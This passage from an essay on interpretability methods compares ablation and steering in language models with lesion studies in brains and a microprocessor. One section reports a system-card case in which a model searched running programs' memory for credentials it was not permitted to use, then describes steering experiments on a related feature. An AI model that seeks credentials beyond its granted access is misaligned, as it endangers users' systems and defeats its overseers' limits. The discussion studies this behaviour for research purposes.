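
λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here v is the new value, m is the midpoint of the pair, and Δ is the partner's value minus the original one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the signal that separates true from false, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. In the example, Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −5. On the false statement, Δ is +2, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of +5, which makes the original signal five times as strong. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be large for pairs whose two values are close together. The experimenter doesn't choose the dose in any of the three standard ablations, and it differs from text to text.

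### States the network never reaches

An edit that changes exactly the intended number may still combine it with others that never occur alongside it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. A researcher takes the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from the point (0, 1). Both values occur naturally, but the patched point (1, 1) is about 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that enough patching of this kind will produce points outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

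Grant and colleagues then tested three methods on real language models: adding the average difference between two kinds of input, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping values along directions chosen by a learning algorithm. Each method moved the activations further from their natural distribution than one natural sample was from another. With the SAE, reconstruction error alone caused this shift, because no features were edited. Steering can move activations further still, and they cite experiments that multiplied feature values by as much as fifteen.

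An unnatural state is often harmless. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 2 to 5 does not change the output. But Grant and colleagues show with a toy network that an unnatural state can also produce the right answer for the wrong reason.

The toy network takes four numbers as input and has three hidden units. It assigns an input to class A if any hidden unit is active, and to class B otherwise. There are two natural inputs of each class. Only the first unit is active on one A input, and only the second is active on the other. The third unit adds the first two input numbers and subtracts the last two. The result is zero or less on every natural input, so the third unit is never active on those inputs.

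A researcher looking for the direction that separates the classes might subtract the average B input from the average A input, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the B input (0, 0, 1, 0) produces (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network classifies as A with a score of 0.5, the same score it gives one of the real A inputs. Both of the units that normally detect class A are inactive, even though the experiment seems to have worked. The whole score comes from the third unit, where 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5.

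The same edit can have effects that a single test would miss. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a context signal that favours it. In the unedited network, a signal below 1 can't produce the answer C, but after the edit, any signal above 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested the edit only with signals below 0.75 would see nothing wrong.

Neuroscientists have this problem too. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes stimulating neurons in patterns that the circuit could produce on its own as an emerging challenge. Defenders of the argument from intervention have a good answer, because researchers can measure how far an edit strays from a model's natural activations. Grant and colleagues modified the algorithm that learns which directions to swap, adding a penalty for straying. With a small penalty, the swaps changed a 7-billion-parameter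 model's answers as reliably as before but stayed closer to its natural activations. In a synthetic task, directions learned with the penalty also transferred better to new classes. Staying closer does not rule out hidden pathways, though, and Grant and colleagues have no general rule for telling a harmful departure from a harmless one.

### When the rest of the system responds

Even if an ablation changes only the intended quantity and stays within the normal range, its effect depends on how the rest of the network responds. The network may partly compensate for the loss, which is called *self-repair* in language models.

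Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual attention heads. A head's *direct effect* is how much its output adds to the score of the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5, removing it should lower the score by 0.5 unless later parts of the model react. If the score falls by only 0.2, later parts have restored 0.3. Across a million tokens of ordinary text, they found self-repair for many heads in Pythia-1B, a small open model, and similar results in other model families. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model predicted the token better without the head.

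Some of this repair involves no backup part at all. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the final activations by a number proportional to their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by less and everything else counts for more. In Rushing and Nanda's account, the change in the correct token's score is:

change = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

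S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by (15 × 0.02) − (0.5 × 1.02) = −0.21, so a drop of about 2% in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this scaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

Real backups also exist. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help to write "Mary". The model normally scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads, and ablating these together with the three main heads does 1.9 times as much damage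 as the sum of their separate effects. Ablating one head at a time would therefore underestimate the importance of both groups, the main heads because other heads compensate for them and the backups because they do little while the main heads are working.

Brains have similar arrangements. Either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus can start a *saccade*, a quick eye movement that shifts the gaze. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion methods in animals, permanently destroying one of these structures impairs an animal's saccades only briefly, but destroying both causes a lasting impairment.

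Otchy and colleagues found that the rest of the system can also mislead researchers in the opposite direction. They used a drug to silence Nif, a small area of the zebra finch's brain that sends signals to HVC, the area thought to generate the timing of the bird's song. The birds still sang, usually within twenty minutes, but their songs lost their normal structure and resembled the babbling of young finches or the songs of adults that have lost HVC. The same drug injected slightly above Nif had no effect, so the disruption was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

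When the researchers permanently destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five other birds, the birds began to sing again two days later, and their songs were much as before. They had not practised in the meantime, so they had not relearned the song. This counts against the obvious conclusion that Nif helps to produce the song.

To find out what happened in between, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped at once, and some of the birds' first songs were badly degraded. Over the next hours and days, the activity and the song returned to normal. HVC seems to need steady excitation from Nif, and it fails when that excitation stops suddenly. The researchers think its neurons then become easier to excite until the circuit works again. Their simulation of this process reproduced the recovery, though they could not exclude other mechanisms.

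Otchy and colleagues found the same pattern in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex ruined the skill. They later destroyed the motor cortex in one of these rats, and ten days after the operation the rat performed as well as it had before. Brief pulses of optogenetic stimulation also disrupted the skill, although they were too weak to make a resting rat move. Otchy and colleagues call an area *permissive* if a behaviour needs its activity but gets no essential information from it, and *instructive* if the area supplies information or computation that the behaviour can't get elsewhere. Nif is permissive for an adult bird's song, although it is instructive when a young bird learns to imitate.

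Ablating part of a language model is more like suddenly silencing Nif than permanently lesioning it. Self-repair happens within a single run, through existing weights, and the model has no slower process that could restore a disrupted later layer. Rushing and Nanda mention cases of "downstream breakage", in which later components perform worse after an ablation, but did not study them. If removing a feature wrecks a behaviour, the feature may therefore contain the information the behaviour depends on, or it may only keep later layers in a range where they can work. Ablation can make a part look less important than it is, as with the name-writing heads, or more important, as with Nif.

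The finch study was a warning about neuroscientists' most precise tools. "The sharper it is, the more careful you have to be," said Bence Ölveczky, who led the study, in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015).

### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the apparent repair is a fixed relation that exists before any ablation, although the word "repair" suggests a reaction to a loss. In four language models, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carry between 53% and 57% of the effect behind a true-or-false verdict. They then weakened or reversed the core's signal by measured amounts and observed how other parts of the network responded.

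Many later neurons turned out to be counterweights. In the intact model they push against the verdict that the core supports. When the core's signal weakens, so does their opposition, and once the signal has reversed far enough they support the original verdict. Within the normal range of activations, a part's contribution followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the dose applied to the core, "own" is what the part contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is the strength of the part's link to the core. A negative γ means the part opposes the core. Of the 81 parts the core could influence, 52 were counterweights, 16 reinforced the core, and 13 had no clear link.

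The formula also shows how a part can look dormant without being switched off. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the contribution is zero in the intact model, where λ is 1. It rises to 0.5 when the core loses its signal and to 1 when the signal is reversed. In an ordinary ablation, the part would seem to switch on as a backup, although it follows the same formula throughout. Gong and colleagues' "dormant" backups may work this way. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the same GPT-2 circuit followed a straight line, all with a negative γ.

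Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation. Ahmad and colleagues think it has one, and that much of the noise comes from uncontrolled doses. Their evidence is strong for the task they studied, but it covers a single true-or-false answer, and they chose most of the model parts for having weights that promote or suppress words about truth. The scaling effect explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked for it, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated, so the relative importance of the causes may differ between tasks.

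### Causal relevance and causal role

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses both the finches and self-repair to distinguish *causal relevance* from *causal role*. A part is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. An ablation that changes the behaviour establishes relevance, but several roles could explain the same result. Silencing Nif, for example, showed that it was relevant to the adult song but not whether it supplied any part of the tune.

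Vilas and colleagues illustrate the difference with speech. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits are causally involved in processing speech, but they understood what the parts of those circuits do only after working out which computational steps speech requires.

Research on editing facts shows that one of the two claims can hold in a language model without the other. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used *causal tracing* to locate facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. In one example, the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 92% when given a prompt about the location of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent the words "Space Needle" reduced this to 0.1%. The researchers then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time, and took a recovery in the probability as a sign that those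 layers carry the fact.

ROME is an editing method that changes weights in one layer so that the model gives a new answer. Its inventors chose an early layer partly because tracing pointed there on average. Across 652 facts, Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between how strongly tracing located a fact in a layer and how well editing that layer worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing had located there. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

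ROME achieved over 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for three other editing methods and for other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The researchers suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". If so, an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others.

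Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where the model carries a fact while processing a prompt, but they treat where changing the weights will alter the answer as a separate question. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence for a localization claim, although researchers often cite it as confirmation. Vilas and colleagues add that a step-by-step account of what the located layers do with the fact might have predicted which edits would work.

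The mismatch does not appear in every model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison in two models that fill in masked words instead of always writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the correlation between tracing results and editing success across layers was 0.98. In Dream it was only 0.33, because edits kept working well past the layers where tracing was strongest. Three localization methods agreed with one another in both models, so the mismatch in Dream was between localization and editing.

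### A feature that works in both directions

Dictionary features raise the same difficulty. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's testing, contains an example. In one recorded task, the model had searched the memory of running programs for passwords and other credentials it had no permission to use. An SAE feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" seemed relevant. If the feature drives risky behaviour, adding its direction should make the model search more, and subtracting it should make the model search less.

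Subtracting the feature reduced the search. The model no longer considered looking through memory and carried on with the task by ordinary means. But adding a moderate amount of the feature also reduced the search, because the model often described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. This happened well before the steering was strong enough to make the model's text incoherent.

Anthropic reports similar results for other features associated with rule-breaking. In some settings, moderate steering made the bad action more common, and stronger steering made it less common. The researchers suggest that these features represent both a forbidden action and its badness, so moderate steering activates the idea of the action and stronger steering triggers refusal. As support, they note that the ten emotion directions most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all negative and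 intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. The similarity was only 0.13 on a scale where 1 means identical directions, so this is weak evidence compared with the steering results.

The researchers steered in both directions, tried several strengths and counted refusals separately, which showed them that "the feature drives the bad act" was an incomplete explanation. If they had only subtracted the feature and counted credential searches, the results would have confirmed that explanation. Their finding applies only to the version of the model they tested. They found that the effects of individual features often changed during *post-training*, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

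### What repeated interventions can settle

Defenders of the argument from intervention can reply that researchers discovered nearly all of these complications through more interventions. Hu and colleagues recommend stating which operation a part supposedly performs, then predicting where and when an ablation should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. Neuroscientists can do this too, as Otchy and colleagues did when they resolved the puzzle of Nif by recording from HVC. But each such test in animals requires surgery and new subjects, while a test in a language model may take minutes.

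Because ablations take little compute, Gong and colleagues can repeat them to find backup heads. They measure how much damage ablating each head does in the intact model, measure it again after removing the three main heads, and rank the heads by the increase. This takes 284 evaluations for the 141 remaining heads in GPT-2 small. The method ranks a randomly chosen known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model and 50% for guessing. Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single parts in an intact model can't always distinguish a silent backup from a part that does nothing.

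They then checked whether the method was only detecting general damage. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 whose removal came closest to disturbing the model as much as removing the main heads did. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, and the rankings were no better than chance. They also removed the main heads while holding the suspected backups at their outputs from the intact model. The model's preference for the right name fell sharply, which confirmed that changes in the suspected backups had been sustaining it. No one could test 5,000 combinations of lesions in an animal, or hold one brain area at its earlier activity while the rest responded freely.

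Neuroscientists can test only a few combinations of interventions, but the results are informative. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement for a short time. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. The two sides therefore hold the plan redundantly, and either can restore the other.

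Measured doses test a theory more strictly because they give it more ways to fail. Hughlings Jackson could not weaken a patient's speech area by half and see whether the symptoms halved. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their straight lines to three doses, then ran two new doses in between. The lines predicted the new results with a typical error of 9% of each part's range. We would not expect straight lines from a reaction that began only after damage. Using only the weights, the researchers also compared the direction the core writes in with the directions later parts read. Parts whose reading directions matched more closely tended to have a stronger link to the core, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

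Researchers still need a hypothesis, even when each experiment takes little compute. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. A researcher could test all of those, but not all of the roughly 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of any size. The dictionary that contained the Arabic-script feature was trained on a much smaller model, yet it has more than eight million pairs of features, and each pair can have different effects at different strengths and on different texts. Gong and colleagues could find the backups efficiently because they knew from earlier work which three heads to remove first.

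## What selective damage shows about separate functions

Neuropsychologists study the mind through patients with brain damage. Because damage to one part of a system can impair a task for many reasons, they look for pairs of opposite impairments. A *single dissociation*, in which damage impairs one task much more than another, does not show that the two tasks depend on different parts. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of someone with an injured knee who walks normally but has trouble running. Both activities use the knee, but running demands more of it.

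In a *double dissociation*, one kind of damage impairs task A but largely spares task B, and another does the reverse. A difference in difficulty between the tasks can't alone explain this pattern. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) describes two patients with reading disorders. PW could read 67% of concrete words (like "table") but only 13% of abstract words (like "justice"). CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones.

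Damage to a single resource can still produce some opposite patterns. Suppose light damage leaves one patient scoring 60% on task A and 80% on task B, while heavy damage to the same brain tissue leaves another scoring 40% and 20%. Each patient does better on a different task, but the first outscores the second on both, so they may differ only in how much tissue they lost. PW, however, reads concrete words better than CAV does, while CAV reads abstract words better than PW does. A difference in severity alone can't produce that pattern if more damage always means worse performance.

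Many neuropsychologists have treated a double dissociation as the best initial evidence for separate modules, components that each perform one function. If damage at X mainly impairs concrete words and damage at Y mainly impairs abstract ones, then concrete words depend more on X than abstract words do, and abstract words depend more on Y than concrete words do. To conclude that X is a module for concrete words, one must also assume that the system is built of parts that match the tasks researchers chose to test. Bullinaria notes that Tim Shallice, one of the method's leading exponents, listed systems without modules that can produce dissociations, including systems whose processing regions overlap. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater argues that each case must be judged on its merits, together with other evidence.

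The assumption is hard to check in a brain because there is no agreed list of its parts. Researchers can check it in artificial systems that they understand and can damage precisely.

### One reading network and two kinds of word

Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, trained a small neural network to read forty words aloud by way of their meanings. Half the words were concrete and half abstract, in pairs with similar spellings such as "tart" and "tact". A word's letters activate ten intermediate units, which activate units for features of its meaning, such as having legs. Ten "clean-up" units receive this rough meaning and send back signals that push it towards the nearest meaning the network has learned. Further layers turn the meaning into speech sounds. Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words an average of 18.2 features and abstract words 4.7, on the theory that concrete words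 have richer meanings.

They then removed random connections, making fifty different lesions at each location and severity. After they removed 20% of the connections from the letters to the intermediate units, the network read 52.7% of concrete words and 25.4% of abstract ones. After they removed 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, it read 28.4% of concrete words and 42.7% of abstract ones. As with PW and CAV, the network read more concrete words after the first lesion than after the second, but fewer abstract ones, so a difference in severity alone cannot explain the results.

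Yet the network has no separate part for either kind of word, and every word passes through the same units. A concrete word activates many features, which together drive the clean-up units strongly enough to repair a meaning garbled by damage at an earlier stage. An abstract word activates few features and gets little help from the clean-up units, so it depends more on the direct route from letters to meaning. Plaut and Shallice found support for this account in the undamaged network, where the clean-up units settled near 0 or 1 for concrete words but stayed near 0.5 for abstract ones. They also predicted that abstract words would be better organized by meaning before clean-up began, but found that concrete words were.

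The clean-up units correct errors in any meaning that drives them strongly enough. Someone who knew only the lesion results might label them "the concrete-word module", which would correctly predict which words severe damage to the units impairs most but would be wrong about what the units do.

Plaut returned to this network in 1995 and looked at individual lesions instead of averages. According to Malharin and colleagues, damage to the direct route usually impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, and damage to the clean-up route usually did the reverse, but random damage to either route could have the opposite effect. A neuropsychologist who saw two "patients" with opposite impairments might therefore infer two modules, even if both lesions were in the same route.

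Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network with no intermediate or clean-up units. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each and damaged all hundred. When they removed connections between letters and meaning, most networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Removing connections among the meaning units almost always hurt concrete words more. Their standard for a double dissociation is lenient because it counts networks with even a small difference between the two kinds of word. With a hundred networks, random variation will make some worse on abstract words and others worse on concrete words. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes this problem in another network with a single mechanism, where apparent double dissociations were the two ends of a bell curve. Published case studies are especially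 prone to this problem because striking patients attract the most attention.

Bullinaria objects that very small networks exaggerate such effects. If a layer has only ten units, losing one can greatly change the output, so single units act almost like modules. In his own simulations of regular and irregular mappings, apparent double dissociations became single ones as he made the networks larger, with regular items surviving damage better. He does not dispute the average results of Plaut and Shallice. He thinks the disagreement is over whether to call the two damaged locations "modules", since they clearly contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees. The double dissociation is therefore still some evidence that the two locations do different things, but it does not show that either is dedicated to concrete or abstract words.

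### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a more thorough test on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulation that gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

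They damaged each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start each game and draw its first image. They describe this as removing the transistor, but the simulation actually forced its input high, so the transistor was stuck on. Damage to 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and damage to 1,560 stopped all three. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

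Jonas and Kording reject the idea of calling a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" just because damaging it stops only Donkey Kong. Transistors make up logic gates, gates make up circuits such as adders, and the processor uses these circuits to carry out the instructions of programs in memory, including the games. Suppose Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction while starting up and the other two games don't. Damaging a transistor needed only for that instruction will then stop only Donkey Kong, although any other program that uses the instruction would need the transistor too. Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would therefore identify the game that the damage stopped without describing what the transistor does.

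Disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong from starting, and disabling another stops only Space Invaders. Together, these lesions form a perfect double dissociation. They are exact, and the chip has no randomness and can't reorganize itself afterwards. Even so, the chip doesn't have a separate part for each game. Unlike the reading network, it does consist of modules, such as its registers and its arithmetic unit, but none of them corresponds to a game.

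Recordings led to similar errors. Jonas and Kording show five transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel drawn on the screen, although none of them is directly involved in setting that brightness. A researcher who had only the recordings could have labelled these transistors brightness detectors.

One objection to the experiment is that three games are too few. Based on the published counts, if Jonas and Kording had tested only two of the games, about 257 transistors would have seemed specific to one of them, averaged over the possible pairs. Adding the third game would have shown that about 133 of those, just over half, were also needed for the third game. A fourth game would probably have ruled out more. Jonas and Kording agree that better tests would help, and suggest making the chip perform the same mathematical operation at every step, but they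 note that it is extremely hard to find a behaviour that requires only one operation from a brain. Most tasks for a language model probably also require more than one operation, although researchers can test a model on far more tasks.

The outcome measure was also crude, because the chip failed the test whether it froze at once or made a small error just before drawing the image. Recording which internal values went wrong first would have given more information about each transistor, but someone who did not know how processors work would not know which values to look for. Jonas and Kording make a similar point about theory when they say that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contains them.

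A third objection is that engineers designed the chip, whereas brains evolved and neural networks learn. Many of the chip's transistors are individually indispensable, while damage to a brain or a trained network often degrades performance gradually. Jonas and Kording agree that generalizing from the chip calls for caution, but reply that it should be easier to understand than a brain because it has only one type of transistor, no noise and a clear architecture.

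For language models, the size of the parts may matter more than who designed them. A transistor is much smaller than an adder, and Jonas and Kording concede that damaging larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might separate broad functions. A dictionary feature might be more like an adder than a transistor. But choosing better parts would not remove the labelling problem. If Donkey Kong were the only game that needed addition to start up, removing the whole adder would stop only that game, and the adder could be mislabelled as a Donkey Kong part.

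### Localizers in language models

Researchers have since used a similar approach to look for separate functions in language models. To choose which parts to damage, many use a *functional localizer*, a test that identifies brain regions or network units by how their responses differ between chosen tasks. Neuroscientists disagree about how far to rely on such tests in brain imaging. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) compared each unit's activations on sentences with its activations on lists of made-up words, where a unit is one entry in a layer's output. They then ablated the units that best distinguished sentences from these lists, which impaired language more than ablating the same number of other units did.

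That result shows that the selected units matter more for language than the comparison units do. If they are specialized for language, other abilities should also survive when they are set to zero. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that the localizer had found outlier neurons rather than a language network. If a few units have unusually large activations on all kinds of text, setting them to zero could disrupt the model generally.

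*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the earlier study, followed it up with stricter controls in 16 models. To find units for *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what other people believe or want, the researchers contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about out-of-date photographs. For mathematics, they contrasted hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. They then ablated the 1% of units the localizer ranked highest and compared the result with ablating the lowest-ranked 1% or a random 1%.

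The highest-ranked units were no more important than the controls. On one mathematics test, ablating the lowest-ranked units did significantly more damage than ablating the highest-ranked ones. On all three tests of theory of mind, ablating the units chosen for mathematics did more damage than ablating the units chosen for theory of mind. The opposite should have happened if the labels were right. Jamaa and colleagues recommend larger and more varied sets of examples, since their contrasts may have been too narrow to find the right units.

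Results for languages look better, though they depend on how researchers choose the neurons. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranked neurons by an estimate of how much changing each one would affect the model's predictions. In all 17 models, ablating Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese more than English, but ablating English-selective neurons did not reliably hurt English more. Ranking neurons by how active they were instead reversed this asymmetry.

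They also added the two effects together and found that, overall, damage hurt the targeted language more in every model. This is weaker than a double dissociation, because the sum can be positive even when both ablations mainly damage the same language. For example, if ablating the Chinese neurons hurts Chinese by 3 points more than English, and ablating the English neurons also hurts Chinese more, by 1 point, the sum is 3 − 1 = 2.

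### Theory of mind and implied meaning

Researchers can also use damage to look for parts that two functions share. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested whether models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for *pragmatics*, which includes understanding what a speaker implies without saying it. They wrote four new sets of localizer stories, 1,400 items in all, with the help of GPT-5. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money he ends up with. Because both questions use the same story, differences in vocabulary or topic matter much less than in the earlier contrasts.

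The team ran eight versions of the localizer on 20 models. Each time, they zeroed up to 1% of the units and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of units that responded least to the contrast. On average, zeroing the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy by 0.25 on theory-of-mind tasks and 0.30 on pragmatic tasks, measured on the scale of their statistical model. These drops were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those from zeroing the least responsive units, which therefore did about three-quarters as much damage.

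Tsvilodub and colleagues had also predicted that general language ability would remain intact. They found no clear drop on two language tests but could not show that pragmatics declined more than general language. Only three of the eight localizers clearly damaged both theory of mind and pragmatics more than their controls did. In follow-up tests with some of the models, ablation hurt *entity tracking* (keeping track of objects and their states) about as much as those two abilities.

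The researchers call their evidence for shared mechanisms "suggestive", which seems fair. Given the entity-tracking result, the units may have the wrong label. To predict where Tom will look for his keys, a model must track where the keys were when he left, and following a conversation may require similar tracking. Two abilities can also fail together because a lesion damages two separate mechanisms. Neuropsychologists have long considered this explanation for symptoms that tend to occur together, since a single stroke often damages neighbouring brain areas. A set containing 1% of a model's units could easily include parts of several mechanisms too.

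### Ablating groups of features

The choice of parts to ablate can also determine whether a dissociation appears. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) ablates groups of directions in small recurrent networks trained on pairs of tasks. Its measure of double dissociation is positive only if each ablation damages its own task more than the other, which avoids the problem of adding two effects together. Dictionary features are also directions, so ablating them might reveal separate functions that ablating single neurons misses.

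Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, ablated groups of dictionary features in Gemma 2 2B. They used an SAE with 16,384 features for each layer and kept the five most active features on each token. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9, and discarded features active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining connected groups were their candidate modules.

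For a prompt about the capital of China, the intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Ablating a group associated with China changed the top answers to "Madrid" at 39%, "Warsaw" at 10% and "Rome" at 9.5%. The model still named capitals, but of the wrong countries. Ablating a group associated with capital cities instead made the top answers "the" at 12%, "China" at 6.7% and "Beijing" at 6.4%. The model had largely stopped naming capitals, but some of its top answers were still related to China. Together, the two results are close to a double dissociation within a single prompt.

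The ablation result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Deng and colleagues chose which groups to call "China" and "capital" partly by looking for ablations with this kind of effect. Their steering experiments, which used differently worded prompts, are a better test. When they ablated one country's group and amplified another's, the model answered for the second country 96% of the time. Changing the relation worked 93% of the time, and changing both worked 90% of the time. For verb transformations, such as past tense or synonym, the corresponding success rates were only 48%, 23% and 19%.

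These results show that the groups give separate control over countries and relations in simple factual prompts, but not that the model itself is organized into such modules. The poor results for verbs suggest that the method does not find equally clean groups for every task. The team also could not have found the groups by reading the features' existing labels. None of the groups from prompts about Spain contained a feature whose label mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" contained features labelled as about Scotland.

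### Comparisons with aphasic patients

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compares damaged models directly with people who have *aphasia*, a loss of language after brain damage. The study used the responses of 88 stroke patients who had named 175 pictures, many of them repeatedly. The researchers gave the same pictures to LLaVA 1.6, a model that processes images and text, after adding random noise to its weights. They varied the layer, the share of units affected and the strength of the noise, which produced about 37 million naming attempts.

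LLaVA produces text without assembling speech sounds, so the team predicted that it would resemble patients in errors of word choice, such as "dog" for "cat", but not in errors that depend on sound, such as "mat" for "cat". For each kind of response, they compared how often each picture produced it in patients and in the model. As predicted, correct answers and three kinds of word-choice error matched. Two kinds of response for which the team had made no firm prediction also matched. The rank correlations for these six ranged from 0.32 to 0.50. The two kinds expected not to match had correlations of 0.11 and 0.08, too low to distinguish from chance.

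The prediction was a good test because it could have failed in either direction, and it held. This result supports a distinction between choosing a word and assembling its sounds, but it does not show where either process happens in the model, because the comparison concerns which pictures are difficult, not which part performs a function. The match might also have a simpler cause. For example, rare objects may be hard for both patients and a damaged model to name, even if the two choose words in quite different ways.

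Damage to largely the same parts of a model can produce opposite symptoms. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model answer like a patient with Broca's aphasia, who speaks haltingly, or Wernicke's aphasia, who speaks fluently but often makes little sense. In 13 pairs of lesions, the Broca-like and Wernicke-like sets had 383 heads in common, compared with 156 expected by chance, even after the researchers excluded heads that the method could not rank. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) concludes that the symptoms of aphasia in people probably reflect how the human brain happens to be organized rather than the structure of language itself.

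Comparing a language model with patients can even introduce a dissociation that the model itself lacks. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) took a method that predicts the site of a patient's brain damage from the patient's errors and applied it to the errors of language models. The method linked errors of meaning and errors of sound to different brain pathways. The researchers warn that this separation may come from the patients on whom they trained the method, not from the language models.

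### What exhaustive damage adds

Researchers can choose exactly which parts of a neural network to damage, which removes several weaknesses of the traditional inference. A neuropsychologist may have only two unusual patients, but a network researcher can make thousands of lesions and see whether a double dissociation is typical or comes from the ends of a distribution. The researcher can also increase the damage in steps, to test whether both impairments come from one shared resource, and count how many units two lesions share. A double dissociation that passes these tests is strong evidence that the tasks depend on the damaged parts to different degrees.

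An "exhaustive" ablation study usually removes each part on its own, which can miss parts whose loss others compensate for. Adding more lesions also cannot correct a poor choice of tasks. Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor, but they could sort the transistors only by game because they had tested only games.

To correct a label like "Donkey Kong transistor", a researcher needs a hypothesis about the part's function that predicts how damaging it will affect new tasks. If a transistor belongs to an adder, damaging it should disrupt any program that adds, including programs unrelated to games. If the units that Tsvilodub and colleagues found keep track of objects, ablating them should impair the model's performance on stories about keys and drawers even when no character has a false belief, but if the units represent beliefs, performance on those stories should not drop.

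## Units defined by a training objective instead of by anatomy

Every study of selective damage must first choose which parts to damage. Broca's folds were defined by anatomists, and the transistors that Jonas and Kording disabled were designed by engineers. Dictionary features come from a training objective instead, and the last argument against the brain analogy rests on this difference. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't start with predefined boundaries, so it can't inherit the wrong ones, as a study that assigns functions to folds might.

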